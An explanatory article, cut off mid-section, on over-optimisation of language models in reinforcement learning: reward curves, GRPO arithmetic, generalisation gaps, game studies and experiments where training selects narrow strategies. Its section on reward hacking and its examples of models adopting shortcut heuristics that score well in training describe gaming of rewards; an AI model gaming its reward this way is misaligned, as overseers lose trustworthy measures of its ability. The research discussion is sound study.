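# Over-optimisation on the training distribution in reinforcement learning: when the highest training reward comes with weaker generalisation

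## What a reward curve measures, and what it leaves out

Over-optimisation on the training distribution is a failure of reinforcement learning in which further training raises a model's score on its training tasks while its performance on other tasks stalls or falls. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers first measured the failure in agents that play video games. Today it matters mostly for large language models. After initial training on text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve these models at mathematics, programming and other tasks that require long reasoning.

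People who train models with reinforcement learning watch a reward curve, which plots training reward against training steps. The training reward is the average score the model earns on its training tasks at each step. A curve that climbs fast and ends high usually means that the run is working. Whether the curve is also a sound way to choose between runs depends on what goes into the average, and so on what happens in a single step.

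### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same problem differently on different tries. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this variation. For each problem in a batch, the model writes several answers, and the training program checks each one automatically, by comparing the final result with a known one or by running code against tests. A right answer typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less, and the updated model gets the next batch. The updates use only the model's own attempts, not worked solutions.

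"Better" needs a yardstick. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the average score of the group of answers to the same problem takes the second network's place. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

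$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token of the answer receives that same number. A positive advantage pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative one pushes it down. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but four answers are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose one of the four is right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$, so the right answer gets $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

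| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The table divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by one less would give the right answer in the one-in-four case an advantage of 1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is. Dividing by the standard deviation also tilts training towards questions that the model gets almost all right or almost all wrong. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human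 Feedback* (2025) points out, these questions have a small standard deviation and hence large advantages. For example, a single right answer among sixteen gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9.

When all four answers score the same, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every advantage is zero, the reward-driven part of the objective is constant, so its gradient, the direction in which the parameters would move, is also zero. Only a KL penalty can remain, an optional term that penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually its own starting point.

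Uninformative groups are common. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the fraction of problems whose answers differ in reward, since only these problems can contribute to an update. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, four answers all receive the same reward with probability $p^4 + (1-p)^4$, which is 12.5 per cent at $p = 0.5$, 66 per cent at $p = 0.9$ and 96 per cent at $p = 0.99$. Larger groups lower this probability, but it still rises as the model improves: with sixteen answers, it is 19 per cent at $p = 0.9$ and 85 per cent at $p = 0.99$. In *DAPO*, an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the share of fully solved problems keep growing during training. They responded by sampling more problems than a batch needs and discarding those with uniform results.

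Unless a system filters out solved problems in this way, they still count in full towards the average reward on the vertical axis after they stop changing the parameters. So near the top of a curve, much of the average comes from these problems, while the updates come from a shrinking set of harder ones.

### The objective for a mixture of domains

Developers rarely train on one kind of problem alone. They mix domains such as mathematics, code and science, and the proportions are the training mixture. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write the goal as

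$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha_d \, \mathbb{E}\left[R_d(p, y)\right], \qquad \sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha_d = 1$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\alpha_d$ is the share of domain $d$ in the mixture, and $R_d(p,y)$ is the score that the domain's checker gives to answer $y$ on problem $p$. The expectation averages over problems from the domain and the model's answers to them. The objective is the sum of the domains' expected rewards, each weighted by the domain's share.

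The reward curve plots a weighted sum of the rewards on each training domain, so it can rise while the reward on one domain falls. Suppose the training mixture is three-quarters mathematics and one-quarter code, and the model scores 0.60 on both. If its mathematics score rises to 0.80 and its code score falls to 0.40, the total still rises from 0.60 to 0.70. A domain outside the mixture has zero weight, so no change in the model's score on it can show up in the curve.

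Training still changes the model's behaviour in domains outside the training mixture, because all domains share the same parameters. Yu, Luo and colleagues show that, to first order, an update on one problem lowers the loss (the quantity that training minimises) on another if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point in opposed directions. Across mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, they found sizeable helpful and harmful interactions that nearly cancelled in total. They measured only domains inside the mixture, where training can respond to harm. The same algebra applies to a domain outside the mixture, but training has no reward there to counteract the harm.

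### Three measurements and the gap between them

Three quantities are needed to see what a run is doing, all on one scale from 0 to 1:

- Training reward, $T$: the average score on the training tasks at a given step.
- In-distribution held-out accuracy, $H$: accuracy on unseen problems from the same sources as the training problems.
- Cross-domain accuracy, $X$: accuracy on kinds of problem that were not in the training mixture.

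Raw reward and accuracy can be on different scales. *DAPO*, for instance, scores a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, then subtracts a penalty for excessive length. Without the penalty, an average reward of 0.6 means that 80 per cent of answers are right.

On the first pass through the data, $T$ and $H$ nearly coincide, because the model has not seen any training problem before it is scored on it. They can diverge once problems repeat. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses runs that go through the data several times, so it set aside 1,000 random problems from about 53,000 and had the model answer each one 16 times every 100 steps.

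Cross-domain accuracy depends on how one defines a domain. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions related to two English collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the report classes every other benchmark as out-of-domain. Accuracy rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH and from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on CMATH, a Chinese test. The CMATH gain is transfer from a narrow training set, so narrow training does not necessarily do harm elsewhere. But CMATH is still school mathematics, so the gain provides little evidence about transfer to code or chemistry.

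The distance from training reward to cross-domain accuracy splits into two parts:

$$T - X = (T - H) + (H - X)$$

$T - H$ is the part of the loss due to new problems of a familiar kind, and $H - X$ is the part due to unseen domains. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) similarly examined why image classifiers lost accuracy on freshly collected test images, separating the effect of years of tuning against the same test set from the effect of a shift in the images themselves. The shift explained most of the loss.

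Suppose a run has training reward $T = 0.90$, held-out accuracy $H = 0.80$ and cross-domain accuracy $X = 0.50$, and a few hundred steps later the figures are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.46. The total gap, $T - X$, has grown from 0.40 to 0.49, with 0.05 of the increase coming from unseen problems and 0.04 from unseen domains. This is over-optimisation on the training distribution, because training reward rose while held-out accuracy stalled and cross-domain accuracy fell. If the later figures had been 0.95, 0.85 and 0.50, the gap would still have widened, to 0.45, but held-out accuracy would have improved and cross-domain accuracy would have stayed the same, so a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) can be better despite a wider gap.

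The size of a gap means little on its own. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as training return minus test return. It warns that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and that the size of a gap may be uninformative where the two rewards are not comparable. The second warning applies to $H - X$, because if the outside domain is simply harder, the difference is large before training begins. The relevant evidence on over-optimisation is how $X$ changes from the starting model onwards. The survey also recommends test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

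### When the reward is right and when it is wrong

"Over-optimisation" had an established meaning before RLVR. Developers who train a model on human preferences usually fit a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise against its predictions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when that goes too far. Human labels are expensive, so they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of the human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. As a language model optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

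$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, beyond which every further step makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Later work keeps this usage: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

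Gao and colleagues class their effect as a special case of reward hacking, in which a system scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In all such cases, the reward gives wrong scores to the answers it grades. Over-optimisation on the training distribution can occur even when the checker grades every answer correctly, because the damage appears on problems that it never grades.

Having a trusted judge regrade the training answers can help distinguish a flawed reward from a problem with what the training covered. If the judge's scores are well below the reward, the reward is flawed. If they match the reward but accuracy elsewhere falls, the problem is what the training covered. For example, *DAPO* used a fixed rule instead of a reward model to avoid reward hacking, but still found that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy.

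Overfitting and reward hacking can also be seen as forms of the same problem. Gao and colleagues observe that overfitting is itself an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Here the measure is the score on a finite sample, and the aim is general ability. This is fair in theory, but the remedies differ in practice. A better checker cures reward hacking but doesn't help when the training mixture leaves out domains that matter.

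### The early evidence from games

The first clean tests used games, because a game's reward is rarely in doubt and a program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, each with a maximum score of 2.1. The best agents reached the optimal training reward in every condition. Their scores on new mazes differed widely, and those trained on only ten mazes did badly in all three versions of the game.

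In that study the training curves were merely uninformative. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where they mislead. In CoinRun, a platform game the team built for the purpose, an agent must reach a coin at the far end of a level. Train and test levels came from the same generator, and all agents trained for the same number of game steps. With a small neural network, the average scores over five repetitions were:

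| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 |

Choosing by training score would select the agent trained on 100 levels, which scored lowest on new levels. A larger network nearly eliminated the difference in training scores (99.39 with 100 levels, 98.11 with unlimited levels), but the scores on new levels were 66.58 and 98.29 respectively. The CoinRun team note that training score is a reasonable proxy for generalisation when levels are unlimited, because the agent is always playing new ones. Even then, they advise against equating faster learning with better generalisation.

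The effect holds across many games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both. In a separate experiment, agents always started on the same level and had to complete each level to reach the next in a fixed order. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

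Procgen also provides evidence that high training reward need not conflict with good generalisation. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels raised the training score as well. The earlier study had found this in a harder variant of CoinRun, where the training score fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, then rose to 15.96 with unlimited levels, while the score on new levels rose from 2.22 to 15.89. Both teams attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum, in which the easier levels in a large set help the agent learn skills for the harder ones.

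These results show that a similar gap is possible in language models, but not how large it would be. The game agents learned from scratch, often on a few hundred levels, whereas a language model already has broad knowledge when reinforcement learning begins. Most of the experiments also used the same generator for training and test levels, so they measured only the part of the gap caused by unseen levels. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes this kind of overfitting from domain shift, where the test conditions differ statistically from the training conditions, and concludes that choosing algorithms by training performance leads to the wrong choice for generalisation.

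*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) tested how well agents trained on a single level or on generated levels could play new ones. Agents trained on one human-designed level of a Zelda-like game scored 6.97 out of 8 on it, but did worse than random play on three of the other four human-designed levels. Training on generated levels let agents generalise to new generated levels, but not always to human-designed ones. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, agents trained on levels that got harder as the agents improved won 57 per cent of the hardest generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones. In Solarfox, an agent trained on generated levels scored 32.43 on new generated levels and between about 22 and 44 on the human-designed ones, though this result comes from a single training run.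 Justesen and colleagues conclude that transfer to human-designed levels depends heavily on how the level generator is built.

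## How maximising training reward can favour a strategy that transfers worse

CoinRun agents with almost the same training score could differ widely on new levels, for a reason that also applies outside games. Reinforcement learning updates favour a strategy based only on the scores it earns on the training tasks. A strategy that also works elsewhere therefore gets no advantage over a narrower one with the same training score, and the updates favour the narrower one if it scores slightly higher.

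A narrow strategy can earn higher training reward even when the checker marks every answer correctly. Suppose every answer in a training set is a whole number below 20. Making a rough estimate from a few features of the problem takes fewer steps than a full derivation, so there are fewer chances to make an error. Memorising the training problems is the extreme case of a narrow strategy.

### A worked example

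Suppose a language model has several strategies for a kind of problem and picks one at random for each answer, choosing strategy $i$ with probability $w_i$. Let $r_i$ be the average training reward of strategy $i$ and $s_i$ its average score on tasks outside the training distribution. The training reward and the reward elsewhere are then

$$T = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad X = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

A simple account of learning borrows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

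$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - T)$$

Strategies that score above the current average gain weight, and those below it lose weight. The scores elsewhere, $s_i$, do not appear in the equation. In its solution, $w_i(t)$ is proportional to $w_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$.

Take three invented strategies:

| Strategy | Starting weight | Score in training | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
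| General method | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Weak method | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The equation then gives the following course, in arbitrary units of time:

| Time | Weight of shortcut | Weight of general method | Weight of weak method | Training reward | Reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
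| 22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Training reward and reward elsewhere both rise at first, mainly because the weak method is disappearing and the other two methods earn more than it does everywhere. The general method grows relative to the weak one by a factor of $e^{0.6t}$. The shortcut grows relative to the general method by a factor of only $e^{0.05t}$, so it displaces the general method much more slowly. Reward elsewhere peaks at about time 7, when training reward is already 0.90. After that, reward elsewhere falls by about 0.25 while training reward rises by less than 0.05, so the training curve alone would show only a long, slightly rising plateau.

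Differentiating the two averages shows why they can part:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \sum_i w_i (r_i - T)^2, \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = \sum_i w_i (r_i - T)(s_i - X)$$

Training reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of training scores across strategies, so it never falls. Reward outside training changes at a rate equal to the covariance between training scores and scores outside training. This covariance is positive while the main difference is between good and bad strategies. It turns negative once the main difference is between a general strategy and one specialised to training, and reward outside training then starts to fall.

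The divergence depends on the numbers and is easy to remove by changing them. If the shortcut starts with zero weight, its weight stays at zero under the equation, and the general method takes over, earning a reward of 0.90 in training and 0.80 elsewhere. The same happens if the shortcut starts with some weight but scores 0.85 in training. If the two strategies tie at 0.90 in training, their starting ratio of one to three persists, and reward elsewhere settles at 0.70.

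Stopping early also helps, but only partly, because by time 7 the shortcut already has nearly a third of the weight and reward elsewhere is 0.66 instead of 0.80. A KL penalty has a similar effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that, under a penalty of strength $\tau$, the best distribution gives each strategy a weight proportional to its starting weight times $e^{r_i/\tau}$. This is the replicator solution at time $1/\tau$, so in the example the best distribution is the row for time 10 with a penalty of 0.1, and the row for time 100 with a penalty of 0.01. No strategy loses all its weight under a penalty, but one that keeps only 2 per cent has little effect. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that one strategy takes nearly all the weight once its lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty.

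Exact ties are rare in practice, but a near-tie can cause the same problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses reward only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and those mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of training, its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. So if training can stop at any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at this one, even though the policy fails badly when the cheese is usually elsewhere. The paper's theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy, not how often it will. In the paper's grid-world experiments, standard training on a fixed distribution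 of mazes did produce this kind of failure.

### How far the idealisation holds

The replicator equation is an idealisation in which the strategies stay fixed and their weights all respond to reward at the same proportional rate.

Some evidence supports treating strategies as fixed. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) classified models' answers to number puzzles, long sums and competition mathematics by reasoning pattern, before and after RLVR. After training, the models used patterns with higher success rates more often, while the success rate of a given pattern often changed little. This was clearest in the number puzzles. But a model can also get better at a strategy it already uses, which would change the $r_i$ and $s_i$ that the example holds constant.

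The assumption about rates is harder to defend. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, note that the replicator equation follows exactly from natural gradient ascent, a method that corrects for how probabilities depend on parameters. Ordinary gradient ascent works on logits, the raw numbers that a softmax function converts into weights, and moves the logit of strategy $i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i - T)$. The extra factor $w_i$ makes the logits of common strategies move faster. In the worked example, the general method's logit would initially rise at $0.3 \times 0.355 \approx 0.11$ and the shortcut's at $0.1 \times 0.405 \approx 0.04$, so the general method would gain weight relative to the shortcut. But Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that every strategy below the top training reward eventually loses all its weight,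 so the shortcut still takes over, but later than under the replicator equation.

When two strategies earn equal reward, ordinary gradient ascent steadily increases the lead of the more common one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive similar dynamics for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and find that, among equally correct strategies, the one with the highest starting probability takes over. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) describe the feedback behind this in diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text over several passes. A path that the model samples slightly more often gets more positive updates, which makes the model sample it even more often. If a general method and a shortcut earn equal training reward, which one takes over therefore depends on which the model favoured before reinforcement learning began.

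A model's starting habits can even outweigh reward. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million parameters from scratch on known mixtures of solved problems, each source with its own recognisable format, and then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K. One model started out writing 62 per cent of its answers in the format of a source called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 per cent in the format of another, TinyGSM. Within one pass through the data, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, the more accurate format. A second model, given twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in its initial training, started with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM answers were again the more accurate. The replicator equation predicts that both models would converge on TinyGSM, but the second converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy.

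In most of the runs, the models converged on the better-scoring format. Models that converged on one format still improved on test sets outside the reinforcement learning data, so converging on one strategy is harmful only when that strategy transfers badly.

### Language models built as mixtures

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the argument by building language models whose strategies they knew in advance. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of multiple-choice school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset. They then wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the output shows which policy produced it.

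Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text, taught Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The training set held 1,500 transcripts, covering 375 questions with each combination of label and character. The team then ran GRPO on 480 questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name.

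After training on label A, the model almost always acted as Alice. On the same kind of science question, its accuracy averaged over five seeds rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B. The original model had scored 65.1 per cent, so reinforcement learning restored an ability it already had under label A and suppressed that ability under label B. Training on label B instead led the model to act as Bob and reversed the result.

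The team measured accuracy by always taking the most probable token, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. As a result, accuracy under label A didn't double when Alice went from giving half the answers to giving all of them. When the team sampled at random instead, in a preliminary run, accuracy doubled from 30 to 60 per cent.

The pattern held across several changes to the design. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, for the condition the model trained on and for the other condition.

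| Set-up | Trained condition | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, Gemma 3 1B | 40.0 → 63.0 | 40.4 → 0.0 |
| Same, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 → 79.1 | 38.5 → 0.0 |
| Same, Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 → 65.0 | 34.5 → 0.0 |
| Same, Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 → 91.8 | 44.3 → 0.0 |
| Wrong letter instead of a refusal | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Two question sets, no labels | 17.2 → 34.3 | 36.5 → 0.0 |
| Language of reasoning instead of names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

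The version without labels is the most realistic. In it, Alice answered ARC-Easy questions and refused questions from RACE-Middle, a set of school reading-comprehension questions, and Bob did the reverse. Training on RACE-Middle wiped out accuracy on ARC-Easy, so the effect doesn't need an artificial label, though the model could still tell the two sets apart by their content.

In the last row, the model reasoned in English or Chinese, and the language determined which label it would answer under. Reinforcement learning under label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40 to 95 per cent, although no reward depended on language. This run included a KL penalty of 0.04, which was too weak to prevent the switch. The Chinese strategy earned almost 0.9 more training reward, and dividing that lead by 0.04 gives an exponent above 20 in the penalised formula.

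A larger version used six labels and twenty policies, one for each possible set of three labels to answer under. Training covered labels A, D and F. Only one policy answers under all three, but nine others answer under two of them and so could earn up to two-thirds as much reward. Training still raised the probability of the policy that answers under all three to nearly 1. Accuracy reached about 60 per cent on the three trained labels and fell to zero on the other three.

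Another experiment used questions labelled with the years 2024 to 2027 and three policies, each of which answers questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. In the fine-tuning data, 80 per cent of examples followed the 2024 policy, 15 per cent the 2025 policy and 5 per cent the 2026 policy. Training on 2025 questions moved 81 per cent of answers to the 2025 policy, and further training on 2026 questions moved 96 per cent to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

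The first of those shifts also tests what happens when two policies earn the same reward. The policies with 2025 and 2026 cutoffs both answer 2025 questions, so training on that year could not separate them by reward. If training had preserved their starting ratio of 15 to 5, 75 per cent of answers would have matched the 2025 cutoff, which is close to the measured 81 per cent. Performance fell short on later years because the starting mixture favoured the 2025 cutoff, and training on 2025 questions left most of the weight on that policy, which refuses 2026 questions.

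These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among existing policies and that this selection can ruin performance outside the training distribution. They are weaker evidence that it favours a shortcut over a general method, because none of the mixtures contains a general method. No character answers under both labels, and no cutoff policy answers for 2027, so some failure was certain whichever policy was selected. A third character who answered under both labels would earn the same training reward as Alice on label A, and the result would depend largely on how common each was at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their constructions as deliberately simple existence proofs. They varied the names, labels and tasks one at a time, and found it hard to make them all more natural at once.

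### Heuristics in scheduling and sequence problems

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on two puzzles. They looked for signs of how the model was solving the puzzles, rather than building strategies into it. In activity scheduling, the model sees a table of activities with start and end times and must choose as many as possible without overlaps. The standard method is to sort the activities by end time and go down the list, taking each one that fits. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, the model sees a column of numbers and must find the longest set of rows, in order, whose values keep rising.

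Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 instances of each puzzle, with 5 to 16 rows, and kept only those with a single best solution so that they could check the size of the solution and the exact rows separately. Training and test instances had different lengths, which left 462 test cases for scheduling and 428 for subsequences. They trained with GRPO for 120 updates without a KL penalty, then took a majority vote over 256 answers to each test problem.

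Rewarding the scheduling model only for the right final number improved both its numbers and its schedules. Its majority vote gave the right number on 68 per cent of test problems, up from about 24, and the right rows on 34 per cent, up from 0.4.

The same reward had a different effect on subsequences. After a few updates the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short final answers. Its majority-vote accuracy reached 58 per cent on length but only about 8 per cent on the rows themselves. A small bonus for keeping the reasoning format made the answers long again but did not restore accuracy on the rows. Nearly all of these answers contained Python code, compared with 35 per cent before training, but the model did not work through the code to reach its result.

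The model may have been able to find the right rows despite its low score on them, since the reward did not depend on reporting them correctly. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded an exact match of the rows instead, the majority vote had the right rows on 42 per cent of subsequence problems and 72 per cent of scheduling problems. The low score was therefore partly due to the original reward, which left out something the designers wanted.

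In the scheduling task, the trained models usually began by listing the activities "sorted" by end time, as the standard method requires. Even with rewards for the right rows, this list was exactly right only about 2 per cent of the time. Alam and Rastogi compare this with the roughly 60 per cent of problems on which at least one of 256 answers had the right rows. That comparison is loose, because something with a 2 per cent chance per answer would happen at least once in 256 answers more than 99 per cent of the time. The majority vote is better evidence. The most common answer was right on 72 per cent of problems, so the model cannot be relying on the whole list, which is nearly always wrong. Partial order may still help, since the longest correctly ordered stretch averaged about half the list, twice as much as before training.

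When only the sorting step was rewarded, the model returned the whole sorted list as its schedule, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. After ten updates, restoring the reward for the right number could reverse this. After thirty, restoring it no longer improved the model's performance even on its training problems. One possible explanation, based on the mixture argument, is that the scheduling strategies had lost almost all their weight, so the model rarely produced a right answer for the reward to reinforce.

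Alam and Rastogi looked for heuristics on the subsequence problem by training a separate statistical model to predict the language model's answers from features of the numbers, such as how often they rise and the length of the longest unbroken run. The features explained none of the variation in the original model's answers, 74 per cent after training with the number-only reward, and up to 87 per cent with the other rewards. Alam and Rastogi took this as a sign that training had amplified systematic heuristics. That inference is shaky because some of the features closely approximate the true length, such as the results of a limited search for the best subsequence, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved every problem properly.

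Repeating the number-only training on Llama 3.1 8B produced similar trends on both puzzles. However, all the tests used the same two puzzles at new lengths, where the heuristics still worked well enough to raise scores. The experiments show that a model can score well using an unsound method, but they don't measure how much that method hurts performance in other domains.

### The same accuracy with different strategies

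Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, come closer to measuring that loss. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the source code of a function on strings of digits, together with an output, and asked for inputs that produce it. The model can work backwards through the code, or it can list candidate inputs and try them. In training, outputs were four to six digits long, several inputs could give the same output, and the model had to find two. They trained the model on eighteen functions and tested it on six others.

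On new functions of the kind used in training, the model reached about 90 per cent accuracy and used derivation in 85 per cent of its answers. The researchers then asked for more solutions, lengthened the outputs, did both, or used functions that change the length of the string. In the three harder conditions, the model used derivation in less than 50 per cent of its answers and often enumerated candidates until it reached its token limit. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent when the researchers only asked for more solutions, but fell to 6 per cent on functions that change the string's length.

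Harder problems would lower any model's accuracy, so a second model is needed for comparison. Pang and Wang trained one on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one solution, where derivation leads to a certain answer. It was about as accurate as the first model on the original kind of problem. On the harder conditions, it used derivation almost twice as often and scored much higher, even though the single-solution problems resembled those conditions less than the original problems did.

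The two models differed little in accuracy on the familiar problems, so the result is closer to the tie in the worked example than to the case where the shortcut scores higher. It also differs from a mixture with fixed weights, because the first model changed strategy depending on the problem, much as Alice's behaviour depends on the label. The puzzles are synthetic, and another language model classified the strategies, counting an answer as enumeration only if it was pure brute force. But nobody built the failure into the model, and the model that failed had learned a sound method and used it on most of the familiar problems.

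## Why reward curves from different training mixtures cannot be ranked directly

The strategies in the last section competed within a single run, on one set of training tasks. Developers also have to choose between runs trained on different mixtures, and the reward curves are usually their first evidence. One curve can be higher or steeper than another just because its mixture has easier problems, even if the two models are equally capable.

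Suppose run A draws 80 per cent of its training problems from an easy kind and the rest from a hard kind, while run B draws only 20 per cent from the easy kind. To isolate the effect of the mixture, assume that throughout training the two models match each other in accuracy on the easy problems and also on the hard ones.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Training reward, run A | Training reward, run B |
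|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Step 200 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Rise | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Run A's training reward ends more than twice as high as run B's and climbs more than twice as fast, yet both models would score 0.55 at step 200 on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard problems. Subtracting each run's starting reward doesn't help, because run A also has the larger rise. Dividing each rise by the distance from the starting reward to a perfect score doesn't help either, because run A covers 59 per cent of that distance and run B covers 20 per cent.

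The mixture can also hide a real advantage. Suppose run B instead ends at 0.95 on easy problems and 0.30 on hard ones, which beats run A on both. Its training reward is 0.43, still far below 0.76. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. With $\alpha_d$ for the share of each kind of problem and $a_d$ for the accuracy on it, the gap between the runs splits into two parts:

$$T_A - T_B = \sum_d (\alpha_d^A - \alpha_d^B)\, a_d^B + \sum_d \alpha_d^A\, (a_d^A - a_d^B)$$

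The first sum is the effect of the mixture (+0.39), and the second is the effect of ability (−0.06). The two curves show only the total, 0.33.

### Starting difficulty and room for improvement

*BenchEvolver* (2026) contains real curves of this sort. The method rewrites programming problems that a model already solves into harder ones. Its developers took 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming tasks. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, write 586 harder variants of the problems it had solved in all five attempts. They kept a variant only if it lowered the model's accuracy without reducing it to zero. They then trained the same model with GRPO on the originals, the variants or both, using two seeds for each mixture.

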